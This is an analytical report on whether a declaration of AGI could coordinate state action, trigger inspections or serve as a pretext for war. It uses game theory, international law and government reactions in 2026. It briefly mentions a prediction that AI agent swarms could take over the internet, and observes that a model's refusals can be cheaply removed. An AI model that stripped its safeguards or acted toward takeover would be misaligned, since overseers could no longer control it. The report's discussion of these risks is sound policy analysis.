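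The biggest weakness of a declaration as a focal point is that it isn't unique. Brockman spoke in September 2026, but Jensen Huang had already claimed in March that AGI had effectively arrived. Rendall and colleagues also cite an October 2023 essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig titled "Artificial general intelligence is already here". If the two exporting governments thought two of these announcements were equally good moments to start their embargo, and each picked one at random, they would have a 50% chance of picking the same one, which is below the 60% they need. With three announcements, the chance would be a third.

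In reality, the governments would hear the claims one after another, which could be even worse for coordination, because every declaration that passes without a response makes the next one less useful as a signal to act. If neither ally reacted to a declaration in March, each would have some reason to expect the other not to react to one in September.

Competing definitions also make a declaration weaker as a focal point. In another of Schelling's puzzles, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to split a $25 tax bill without talking. Most people split it in proportion to income, with the poorer person paying $10 and the richer one $15. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most people fell back on an even split, because the extra facts obscured the clue they had used to coordinate. The many tests for AGI could have the same effect, since an official who thinks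 a system fails one test can't be sure which test his counterpart has in mind.

Schelling suggests that a negotiator who dislikes the obvious outcome can confuse matters by finding several definitions for every term. If Washington were worried about how foreigners might react to a company's claim to have built AGI, it could publish three respectable definitions and point out that the system met only one. This would probably work better than a flat denial because, in Schelling's view, somebody who rejects a proposal shows that he has heard it, and the proposal can stay prominent as long as nobody makes a rival one.

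For the same reason, a claim may still serve as a focal point after the speaker quickly takes it back. In early 2026, Altman told Forbes that OpenAI had basically built AGI, then retreated a few days later. A government that badly needed a date could still have used the day of that remark. But it would not have known whether its allies still took the remark seriously, and that doubt alone could have kept its estimate below 60%.

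A declaration can settle when allies act, but they would also need to have agreed beforehand on what to do. A store sign that directs separated couples to meet at the information booth gives them a place to go, but "Welcome to the AGI era" doesn't specify any action for a foreign government. Two allies could both decide that the moment had come, and one might stop its exports while the other sent a diplomatic protest.

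Together, Brockman's remarks were conspicuous enough to be a focal point, but there were too many similar claims and no agreed response. Schelling says his analysis shows where to look for the terms of a tacit agreement, not how likely the parties are to reach one. Later experiments have supported his theory mainly in games where the players' interests coincide, and governments' interests seldom do.

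### An official finding or a government's endorsement

An official body that announced a finding of AGI would solve some of these problems. In one of Schelling's puzzles, a man loses $16 and a stranger finds it. Each has to write down a claim, and neither gets any of the money if the claims add up to more than $16. A respected mediator suggests $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder. All fifteen people who tried the puzzle followed his suggestion. Schelling thinks fact-finding reports often work this way, and that the specific suggestion influences people more than the facts do. An official finding could therefore be a better focal point than a company's claim even if it were no more accurate.

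However, Myerson writes that an arbitrator can coordinate people only if they agree on who has jurisdiction and when the judgment is final. Otherwise, whoever dislikes the result will look for another arbitrator. The expert panel in the October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had jurisdiction over a contract between two American companies, and no foreign government had accepted its authority. If an American panel found that OpenAI had AGI and a Chinese panel found that it didn't, there would be two possible focal points instead of one.

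Myerson also thinks that the habits that help people within one society agree can make agreement between societies harder, because people come to see their own sources of authority as universal and fail to recognise anyone else's. An American official might regard a US government laboratory's finding as clearly final, while a Chinese official saw it as political. The two governments could avoid this by setting up a joint body, but they would have to do so before anyone declared AGI, because afterwards each would know which answer it wanted.

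A government's endorsement of a company's claim would be a stronger focal point in some ways. A country has many AI executives but usually only one head of government, and a president's formal statement is harder to dismiss than a remark at a product launch. If the American president announced that an American company had built AGI, foreign governments would have a single date and would all expect one another to discuss it, which would make joint action easier to organise. Rivals would also have more to fear, and so more reason to want joint action, because the president would be associating the state with the system.

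Rivals might still not treat the declaration as unique. Beijing could respond a week later by endorsing a Chinese company's claim, and other governments would then have to decide which announcement marked the change.

### An agreed moment for restraint

The reasoning in the embargo example also applies to actions that aren't hostile. Suppose the two governments are the United States and China, and the action is to stop training more powerful models while inspectors visit both countries' data centres. Each gains 4 if both stop, but a government that stops alone falls behind and loses 6. Each should again stop only if it thinks the chance that the other will stop is above 60%, and a declaration could raise its estimate of that chance, as it could for an embargo.

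Focal points have limited wars before. Germany and the Western Allies didn't use poison gas on each other's forces in the Second World War, though Japan used it in China, and Schelling regards the restraint as a largely tacit agreement. Both sides might have preferred a more complicated rule, such as allowing gas only against soldiers or only in defence. But neither could be sure what the other would propose, and "no gas" was simple enough for both to arrive at without discussion. Schelling later made the same argument about nuclear weapons in *Arms and Influence*. In a passage quoted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, he observes that anyone who proposes to allow ten nuclear weapons will have to explain why not eleven.

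A rule that inspections begin when a company formally declares AGI would have some of this simplicity. Two governments could easily agree on whether a company's board had published a declaration, so they could start inspections even if they argued for years about whether the system was AGI.

Whether a marker like this would help depends on what each side wants. Myerson contrasts his friendly-or-aggressive game with a prisoners' dilemma, in which a player does better by being aggressive whatever the other does. In his version, two friendly players get 30 each and two aggressive players get 20 each. If only one is aggressive, that player gets 50 and the other gets nothing. A focal point can't help here, because the only stable outcome is for both players to be aggressive. If the United States and China would each rather keep training models while the other paused, no declaration would get them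 to pause.

The two governments might do better if the pause were only the first step. Myerson adds a second round in which the players can settle on either 50 each or 20 each, and assumes they will settle on 50 only if both were friendly in the first round. A player who cheats in the first round gains 20 but gets 30 less in the second, so both have a reason to be friendly throughout. Similarly, a short pause for inspections might hold if both governments expected it to lead to something they valued more, such as a lasting agreement.

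The preparation would have to happen early. Schelling recommends that adversaries decide in advance who would send and receive messages in a crisis and who could mediate. He also sees why one side might refuse. Leaders who think a crisis will be impossible to control may be more careful about starting one, so their rival may want to keep them worried. A government could refuse to discuss what should happen after an AGI declaration for the same reason.

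One side could still propose a plan on its own. If China announced that it would send a delegation to Geneva ten days after any company formally declared AGI, the plan could be useful even if American officials never accepted it. They would know that the Chinese expected them to remember it, and if a declaration caused alarm in both capitals, Geneva would be the obvious place to meet.

The main problem with using a declaration to trigger inspections is that companies decide whether to make one. A company that wanted to avoid inspectors would stop using the word AGI. Levin and Maas propose a shared set of measurements that would act as a "fire alarm" by showing how close the field was to a point from which a huge state programme could reach AGI within a few years. If governments tied inspections to such measurements, a company couldn't avoid them by keeping quiet. Governments would lose the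 simple yes or no of a declaration, but Schelling observed that bargainers are drawn to round numbers, which suggests that they could still agree on a threshold. They would also have to let outsiders take the measurements, and Rendall and colleagues consider states' willingness to accept that much monitoring a key issue for any agreement to restrict superintelligence.

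## Whether a declaration could serve as a ground for war

A government that heard a declaration of AGI could propose inspections, stop its mineral exports or go to war. It might go to war because the declaration convinced it that it was about to fall under another country's power, or because it had decided on war months earlier and wanted a reason to give in public.

In the spring of 1914, Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, argued for an early war because Russia would finish rearming in two or three years. The assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June didn't change that calculation, but it gave Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary, a casus belli against Serbia. A state can also manufacture a pretext. On 31 August 1939, SS men staged an attack on a German radio station at Gleiwitz and blamed it on Poland, which Germany invaded the next morning.

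A government that used an AGI declaration as a pretext for war wouldn't need to stage an incident, since it could quote the other side's announcement. Outsiders might still work out its motive from the timing and the target. If troops had been gathering for months before the announcement, the announcement didn't cause the war. A state that feared American AI would probably attack data centres, while one that wanted an excuse might seize territory it had claimed for decades. Taiwan would be the hardest case. Rendall and colleagues point out that the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and that its disputed status already raises fears of war, so an invasion would fit either motive.

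### Why a promise of moderation may not be enough

If a declaration did cause a war, the most likely reason would be what political scientists call a commitment problem, which Fearon described in 1995. A state that is gaining power can't bind itself to moderation, and this can prevent a bargain that both sides would prefer to fighting.

Suppose the United States and a rival share benefits worth 10 a year for the next ten years, or 100 in all. If they fought today, each would have a 50% chance of winning everything and would lose 10 in the war whoever won. Fighting is therefore worth 40 to each side, so both would rather split the benefits evenly and get 50.

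Now suppose AGI will cut the rival's chance of winning to 10% after one year. From then on, the rival can't credibly threaten to fight, because a 10% chance of winning the remaining 90 is worth less than the cost of the war. The United States could then keep everything. Even if it gave the rival all of this year's benefits, the rival would get only 10, compared with 40 from fighting now. A binding promise to go on sharing would prevent the war, but no court could enforce one against the United States.

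Neither side in this example is misinformed about the other. Patell and Guest cite a 2006 article by the political scientist Robert Powell as the standard demonstration that a shift in power can lead to war even between states with complete information. Better intelligence would therefore not always prevent war.

The size and speed of the shift matter a great deal. If the rival's chance of winning fell only to 45% and stayed there, fighting next year would still be worth 30.5 to it. If it also received all of this year's benefits, waiting would be worth 40.5, slightly more than fighting now, so the two sides could stay at peace.

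A declaration of AGI could make war more likely by persuading a rival that its position will get much worse very soon. But if the military balance has already shifted, it is too late for the rival to attack before that happens. A declaration would therefore be most dangerous if the rival believed it and the system had not yet changed the military balance.

There might well be an interval between the arrival of AGI and any dominance it brings. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state would have to turn it into wealth, power and influence at a reasonable cost, and might not succeed. This interval would give rivals a reason to stay calm, but also time to attack if they were frightened.

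### When an attack would pay

As a simple rule, an attack is worthwhile for the rival only if *p* × *s* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability that the United States is gaining a decisive strategic advantage, *s* is the chance that an attack would stop it, *L* is the loss the rival would avoid, and *C* is what the rival would lose by attacking. The figures here are illustrative, with *L* set at 100.

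| Action | Chance of success (*s*) | Cost (*C*) | Attack pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military attack that would probably fail | 30% | 40 | Never pays |
| Sabotage | 30% | 10 | 33% |
| Military attack that would probably succeed | 90% | 40 | 44% |

A military attack that would probably fail doesn't make sense even for a rival that is certain of the danger, because it would lose 40 to avoid an expected loss of 30. Sabotage has the same chance of success but involves a small enough loss to be worthwhile when *p* is 33%. A military attack that would probably succeed breaks even at 44%, but a rival that could choose sabotage instead would do better with sabotage until *p* reached 50%.

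In the earlier example, a company's own declaration raised a rival's belief that the company had AGI from 10% to 18%, and a panel's verification raised it to 57%. If AGI always brought a decisive advantage, the declaration wouldn't justify any of the actions in the table, but the verification would justify sabotage or a military attack that would probably succeed.

But *p* is the probability of a decisive advantage, which AGI might not bring. If AGI has a one-in-five chance of bringing one, as assumed earlier, *p* would be less than 4% after the company's declaration and about 11% after the panel's finding, so none of the three actions would be worthwhile. Even a rival that accepted the panel's finding would have to put the chance of AGI bringing a decisive advantage above 58% for sabotage to be worthwhile, and above 78% for the better military attack.

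A declaration could more easily tip the balance in favour of an operation that would do the attacker little harm. If the attacker lost only 1 by breaking into a laboratory's network and had a 30% chance of stopping the project, the operation would be worthwhile once *p* exceeded 3.3%. With the same one-in-five chance, the company's declaration would raise *p* from 2% to 3.6%. A company's unsupported word is therefore a much more plausible reason for covert sabotage than for war.

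The result depends heavily on how the rival values the two possible disasters. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, assumes that the first country to achieve AGI would in effect end the sovereignty of the second. He models a race to deploy AGI rather than a decision to attack, but a government that shared his assumption would set *L* very high. If *L* were 1,000, even the military attack with the lower chance of success, which would probably fail, would be worthwhile at 13%. However, the cost of attacking a nuclear power is also enormous. If *L* stayed at 100 and the better attack carried a 5% risk of a nuclear war that would cost the rival 1,000, the attack's expected cost would rise from 40 to 90, and it would break even only if the rival were certain of the danger.

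The rule also assumes that a rival must attack now or never. Suppose a rival with a *p* of 57% could wait three months and learn for certain whether the United States was gaining a decisive advantage. Waiting would spare it a pointless war 43% of the time. With the better attack, it should wait if its chance of success, 90% today, would still be at least 60% after three months. A rival would therefore feel the most pressure to act at once if the company were about to copy its system to many secure sites.

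### How likely preventive war is

Patell and Guest observe that researchers disagree dramatically about how likely preventive conflict is. They put Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed deterrence by sabotage and called it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), at the high end and Burdette and his co-authors at the low end.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains that MAIM relies on covert sabotage and open cyberattacks, with physical attacks as a last resort. If states followed MAIM, a company that declared AGI would be inviting sabotage, and its government would probably want it to keep quiet.

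Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that covert sabotage may stop working as AI improves surveillance. If leading projects also became very resistant to cyberattack, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable. The rule supports this concern. If better security cut the chance of successful sabotage to below 10%, sabotage that cost 10 would never be worthwhile, and a frightened rival would have to choose between a military attack and doing nothing.

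Burdette and Demelash think war is unlikely, but they rate a war to preserve an AGI monopoly as more likely than a war to prevent one from forming. A plausible reason is that a state that already had AGI would know what the technology could do, and might expect its own system to reduce its losses in a war. The second country to declare AGI could therefore be in more danger than the first. If OpenAI had AGI and a Chinese laboratory then announced its own, Washington would be deciding whether to attack.

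A report by CNAS, an American think tank, recommends that US officials use an exercise to work out when and how they would try to block a Chinese AGI project, and that they prepare to steal the technology if China succeeds first. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, describes the report as suggesting military strikes on Chinese data centres. An exercise falls far short of a decision to attack, but Chinese officials who read either the report or the database entry would have some reason to tell their own companies not to announce AGI.

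Beliefs about AI may affect the risk of war more than the technology itself. In his newsletter *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) discusses a later version of the Burdette paper and asks whether the AI race makes war more likely. He answers, "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". He sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because explaining how much AI could change the world might also make governments more willing to fight over it. A company that publicly declares AGI decides for everyone to take that risk.

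According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but it could also discourage leaders from taking great risks while it is unclear how large or near the danger is. A declaration might remove some doubt about how near the danger is, but it would provide little information about how large it is.

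Rendall and colleagues doubt that a preventive war would happen, with an evident intelligence explosion as the main exception. They argue that cyberattacks might not eliminate an AI programme, and that strikes on data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country over what looks like harmless activity. But they think a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

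That exception may be less remote than it sounds. Rendall and colleagues themselves write that the early stages of such an explosion are arguably visible already, because AI coding agents do so much of AI engineering. Much therefore depends on what would make an explosion "evident" to a foreign government. A declaration of AGI probably wouldn't be enough. A company's announcement that its AI was now designing its own successors, followed within a few months by several much better models, would come closer.

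Experts also disagree about whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence, and how much a rival feared losing would depend largely on that question. Some analysts worry that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers or enable missile defences to stop every incoming missile. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. If he is right, a nuclear-armed rival has much less to lose by coming second. Rendall and colleagues add that even an unjustified fear of a disarming strike could make a state quick to attack in a crisis.

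None of these researchers can point to a war that a state started over a computer program, so their estimates rest on theory and on analogies with older weapons. On the evidence they offer, a declaration alone is unlikely to start a war between nuclear powers. The risk would be greater if the declaration came during a crisis over something else.

### The law on striking first

A state that attacked would probably claim that its attack was legal. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force against other states. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and the Security Council can authorise force. A company's claim to have built AGI is not an armed attack, so to claim self-defence the attacker would have to argue that one was coming.

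Lawyers disagree about when such an argument can succeed. Some read Article 51 literally and allow self-defence only once an attack has begun. Others allow it against an imminent attack and often rely on the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, said Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

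A launch briefing falls far short of that standard, but some governments and lawyers prefer a looser one. The American National Security Strategy of 2002 argued that the idea of an imminent threat had to adapt to enemies who could strike without warning. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed that states should also consider how much harm an attack would do and whether they would have another chance to prevent it. A rival could therefore argue that it would lose its last chance to defend itself once the United States had a working AGI, but it would still need evidence that the United States intended to attack.

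The closest precedent is probably Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in June 1981. Israel argued that Iraq would use the reactor to make nuclear weapons and that the attack had to happen before the reactor started operating. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. A reactor that might produce material for bombs is much better evidence of a military threat than a company's statement about a general-purpose computer program.

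A state that attacks secretly may not need a public justification. Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, didn't admit it until 2018, and faced few protests. A government that sabotaged an American laboratory would probably prefer silence too, so a declaration would be more useful for justifying open war than for justifying the covert operations it is more likely to provoke.

Under the Charter, a state facing a serious threat that isn't yet imminent should take it to the Security Council. This wouldn't help China or the United States against the other, because each can veto any resolution, but the two could act together against another country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would "disrupt ASI development if needed". It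 would ban anyone from training a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, a limit that inspectors could check regardless of what the company called the model. Governments can consent to inspections by joining such a treaty, but members would still need the Council's authority, or a valid claim of self-defence, to bomb a data centre in a country that had refused to join.

### A company's words and its government's responsibility

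Even a rival that took OpenAI's declaration seriously would have to explain why the United States is responsible for it. The usual guide is the 2001 articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Under Article 8, a private group's conduct counts as an act of the state if the group acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Under Article 11, a state also becomes responsible for conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own.

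Article 8 sets a demanding test. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. The court held that this support alone didn't make the United States responsible for the rebels' abuses, because it had not been shown to control the operations in which they committed them. American AI companies sell to the government, and Patell and Guest mention military contracts worth up to $200 million for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But buying a company's products gives the government much less control over the company's announcements than the United States had over the Contras.

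The standard example for Article 11 is the hostage crisis in Tehran. Militants seized the American embassy in November 1979, and the court could not attribute the initial attack to Iran. Iran's leaders then approved the occupation and decided to continue it, which made it an act of the Iranian state. Approval alone usually isn't enough. The Commission's commentary distinguishes between a government that merely welcomes others' conduct and one that adopts it as its own.

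Attributing a declaration to a state would not settle whether a rival could attack, because attribution only makes the state responsible for what somebody did. Building a powerful AI system, or claiming to have built one, is not in itself illegal. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that international law sets no general limit on a state's armaments beyond the limits it has accepted, and no treaty forbids AGI. Even if a rival proved that the White House had dictated OpenAI's declaration, it would still have no right to attack.

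The same problem affects milder responses. International law lets a state take countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts short of force, to make another state stop breaking the law. A rival couldn't justify hacking a laboratory as a countermeasure just because the laboratory had declared AGI, since the United States would not have broken any obligation.

### If the government endorses the claim

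If the president congratulated OpenAI on building AGI, very little would change legally, because he would be approving the company's work without taking it over. If he instead announced that the system now belonged to the United States and that the armed forces would operate it, the state would clearly be responsible for how it was used, but neither statement would be an armed attack.

A threat would change the legal position more than a declaration alone. If the president said that AGI had made another country's nuclear forces useless and that its leaders had a week to accept his terms, he could be breaking Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which prohibits threats of force as well as its use. The other country could then consider countermeasures, and it would have a much stronger argument that an attack was imminent.

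An endorsement would matter more politically than this. A rival can reasonably doubt that Washington could take over a private company's system and use it well. A president who endorsed the claim and announced a military programme would reduce that doubt. Suppose the rival already put the chance of AGI at 57%, and the programme raised its estimate of the chance that AGI would bring a decisive advantage from 20% to 60%. Then *p* would rise from about 11% to 34%, just enough to make the sabotage in the table worthwhile.

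A president's endorsement of the declaration would also make a better pretext for war. A state that went to war over a chief executive's remarks would look ridiculous to many of the governments whose support it wanted. Quoting a president would be more persuasive, especially if he had boasted about what AGI would do to America's enemies.

### What the declarer's government could do to reassure a rival

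Patell and Guest propose a policy of restraint, in which the United States would try to show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They regard this as self-interest rather than a concession, since even a war the United States could win would be very damaging. As a precedent, they point to the Cold War, when the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a nuclear war.

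Restraint faces two difficulties, which Patell and Guest call the power shift and type shift problems. The power shift problem is that penalties that restrain the United States today might not matter to it once it had overwhelming power. The type shift problem is that American intentions could change, through an election, for instance, or because so much power changed the people who held it.

Spending money up front wouldn't solve either problem. An expensive gesture can show good intentions when only a well-meaning state would pay for it, but here an aggressive state would be even keener to pay, because it has more to gain from avoiding a preventive war until it is strong enough to dominate everyone. Patell and Guest see more promise in costs that the United States could recover later by keeping its word. For example, it could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its promise.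 It would be difficult to make the deposit large enough to outweigh the gains from breaking the promise.

The United States could also try to make aggression impossible by building AI systems that lacked dangerous abilities or refused to use them against other countries. Developers already write model specifications, which set out how a system should behave, and these could include respect for other countries' sovereignty. But developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and somebody with access to a model can cheaply remove its refusals. A rival would also need to know that the United States had no second system in a secret data centre.

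Even partial reassurance could make sabotage or an attack less worthwhile, however. Suppose it persuaded a rival that the United States had only an even chance of using a decisive advantage against it. The expected loss would fall from 100 to 50, and sabotage would be worthwhile only if *p* exceeded 67%, up from 33%. For the military attack that would probably succeed, the threshold would rise from 44% to 89%. Patell and Guest add that a rival that expected to catch up would need to trust American restraint only until it did.

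Other proposals would make coming second less frightening. In Tan's model, sharing enough of the winner's gains removes the pressure to deploy AGI recklessly, and it should also weaken the case for an attack. If the rival trusted a sharing agreement that cut its loss from 100 to 40, even the military attack that would probably succeed would do the rival more harm than it prevented. But the rival would have to believe that the winner would keep sharing, which brings back the commitment problem.

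Resilience depends less on trust. Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance as an alternative to threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, so that it can avoid strategic disaster however AGI arrives. If China did the same, each side would have less to fear from the other's declaration. But some of these defences could look like preparations for war, since a country that can withstand retaliation is freer to attack.

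Washington would need to begin most of this work before any company declared AGI. It could offer reassurance within an hour of an announcement, but Patell and Guest class private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk, which is weakest when the stakes are this high. They still see a use for regular diplomacy, partly because it could help Washington find out whether a rival believed its promises. Without that contact, Washington might not discover the rival's doubts until the rival had decided to attack.

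## How governments have responded to AGI claims and to demonstrated capabilities

No government seems to have replied publicly when Greg Brockman said on 3 September 2026 that the AGI era had begun. China's foreign ministry did reply that month to an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about how to slow AI development and keep advanced chips out of China. This contrast is some of the best evidence so far of how a rival state treats a declaration of AGI, though it comes from a single month in which a lot else was happening.

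### After Brockman's claim

China's official news agency, Xinhua, covered the launch of GPT-6 Astra without using the term AGI. In *OpenAI发布新款模型GPT-6 Astra*, Wu (2026) listed the model's price and features and explained that it was OpenAI's first to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI defines a model at that level as one that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human help.

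The omission may not mean much. Wu drew on OpenAI's written material, which doesn't call Astra AGI, while Brockman made his claim at a press briefing. Chinese readers could also find the claim in *AGI时代来了？* ("Has the AGI era arrived?"; Qin, 2026), which quoted Brockman's welcome to the AGI era the day after the launch. The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, published the article and a Chinese science news site republished it, so the censors evidently didn't think the claim was too dangerous to print.

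Russian coverage was similar. Sputnik's *GPT-6 Astra降世，OpenAI：歡迎來到AGI時代* (2026), from the Chinese-language service of a Russian state news agency, quoted Brockman's welcome to the AGI era in its headline. It also covered OpenAI's competition for business customers and reported that the company had confidentially filed a prospectus in June. Kommersant's *OpenAI представила новую ИИ-модель GPT-6 Astra* also quoted Brockman, but spent more space on the cyber rating and on how hard it would be to stop a system that works alone for long periods.

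Kommersant's *Интеллект открыл новую эру* quotes two people in the Russian AI business on the launch, neither of whom speaks for the Russian government. Roman Dushkin, who runs an IT company, said that there is no single definition of AGI. Alexander Gorny, who founded an AI club, thought Astra was a small step rather than a breakthrough.

Foreign governments' silence is only weak evidence that they treat a declaration of AGI as marketing. A government has no reason to answer an advertisement, but an alarmed government might also have kept quiet, either to avoid admitting how far behind it was or to hide its plans.

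The apparent lack of government comment is somewhat stronger evidence that the claim did not become a focal point. Governments that wanted to act together would have had to talk to each other, and some of them would probably have mentioned the date. China's foreign ministry takes questions on most weekdays, so reporters had about six chances to ask about Brockman's claim before Amodei published his essay. The ministry seems not to have addressed it in those sessions.

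No state publicly cited the claim as a ground for war. Less than three weeks later, China's leader, Xi Jinping, was in the United States on a state visit.

### The reply to Amodei

Amodei published his essay on 12 September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development*, he wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, and called for continued limits on selling China advanced chips and the equipment to make them. He also predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers slowed down. He added that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation.

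The next day the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, "packed with containment provisions". On Monday a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, responded to a question about the essay by warning against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The Global Times's English version has "spreading threat narratives" instead of "fear-mongering", which is closer to the Chinese and sounds less like an insult.

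The reporter who asked the ministry about the essay named Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk as people who wanted companies to slow down, according to *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (Wu and Cao, 2026). In the version in Sputnik's *中国外交部：散播各种威胁叙事只会干扰人工智能全球治理进程* (2026), the reporter also cited the claim that a Chinese advantage in AI could threaten American national security, so the essay reached the ministry partly as an accusation against China. In the reported reply, Guo named nobody and did not mention AGI, chips or a takeover of the internet.

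The demand for chip controls probably provoked Beijing most, since that is what the Global Times attacked. A few days earlier, China's commerce ministry had reacted in much the same way to a joint advisory from the FBI and two other American agencies. The agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, which means using another company's model to train your own. The ministry called the accusation groundless and said the United States wanted a "monopoly of the AI industry". In both cases, Beijing was answering a charge that Washington could use to justify new restrictions.

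Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society, an American policy organisation, explained the Chinese view to the Associated Press. If the United States wants China's help with safety while restricting its access to computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Amodei had asked for both cooperation and restrictions, and the Chinese replies dealt mainly with the restrictions.

The comparison with Brockman's claim isn't entirely fair, however. Guo was answering a question, and perhaps nobody asked him about Brockman. Amodei also wrote at length about China, while Brockman's reported remarks were about his own product. Donald Trump had joined the argument by the time Guo spoke. etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國外交部：散播人工智能威脅敘事不符合任何一方利益* (2026) reports that on 13 September Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that negative forces were exaggerating the risks. Guo, speaking ten days before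 a summit, may have been replying to this wider debate.

For a fairer test, a reporter would need to ask the ministry directly whether it accepts that an American company has built AGI. Outsiders would learn more even from a refusal to answer than from the silence after 3 September.

### Demonstrations that nobody called AGI

Governments have responded quickly to some AI systems that their makers didn't call AGI. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul. Two days after the last game, South Korea's government announced about one trillion won (then roughly $860 million) for AI research over five years. Officials had already been preparing an AI programme, so the match probably sped up the announcement rather than creating the policy.

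In May 2017, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked Go player, in Wuzhen, China. Two months later the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Work on the plan had begun before the match, but many Chinese officials and scientists remembered AlphaGo as a shock, and Patell and Guest note that military researchers treated it as a sign of American state power.

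DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model at a much lower price, and anyone could download it. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, and Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app within days. Taiwan and Australia then barred it from government devices.

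China's leaders responded to R1 too. In February Xi invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a televised meeting with the heads of the country's biggest private companies. In April the US government restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with earlier US export rules. DeepSeek says its long-term goal is AGI, but it didn't claim that R1 was AGI, and none of these governments needed to decide whether it was. Trump was worried about competition and the Italians about personal data.

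Claude Mythos Preview is the closest comparison with Astra. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release the model to the public because it was so good at finding flaws in software, and it gave selected companies access so that they could repair their systems first. That week the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the then chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, met the heads of large American banks to discuss the danger. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model and published an evaluation the same month. Officials could act because they knew of a specific danger to specific institutions, which the word AGI doesn't identify.

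| Event | What governments had in front of them | First prominent official response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, 15 March 2016 | Public games | South Korea announces research funding | 2 days |
| DeepSeek releases R1, 20 January 2025 | A model that anyone could download | Trump calls it a wake-up call | 7 days |
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | Evidence of a hacking ability | American officials meet bank chiefs | Same week |
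| Brockman welcomes the AGI era, 3 September 2026 | A claim and a new model | None known | – |
| Amodei publishes his essay, 12 September 2026 | A demand for chip controls and a slowdown | Trump comments, then China's foreign ministry | 1 and 2 days |

AlphaGo and DeepSeek's R1 are a biased sample, because people remember them partly for the government reactions and forget demonstrations that officials ignored. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved a fifty-year-old problem in predicting the shapes of proteins, but it drew nothing like the response to R1. Governments seem to react when a demonstration affects something they already have to manage, such as a stock market or a banking system.

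Astra was also a demonstration of capability, which further complicates the comparison. It came with an official warning about its hacking ability and very high scores on difficult tests, and Beijing doesn't seem to have responded to those either. So the record doesn't show that Beijing would have responded if OpenAI had launched the same model without mentioning AGI. By September, officials had also seen several alarming models in a row and may have been getting used to them.

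### "Super intelligence" in Washington

Beijing was ignoring the term AGI, but the White House had adopted a stronger one, "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that after Xi's visit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" as their term for AI.

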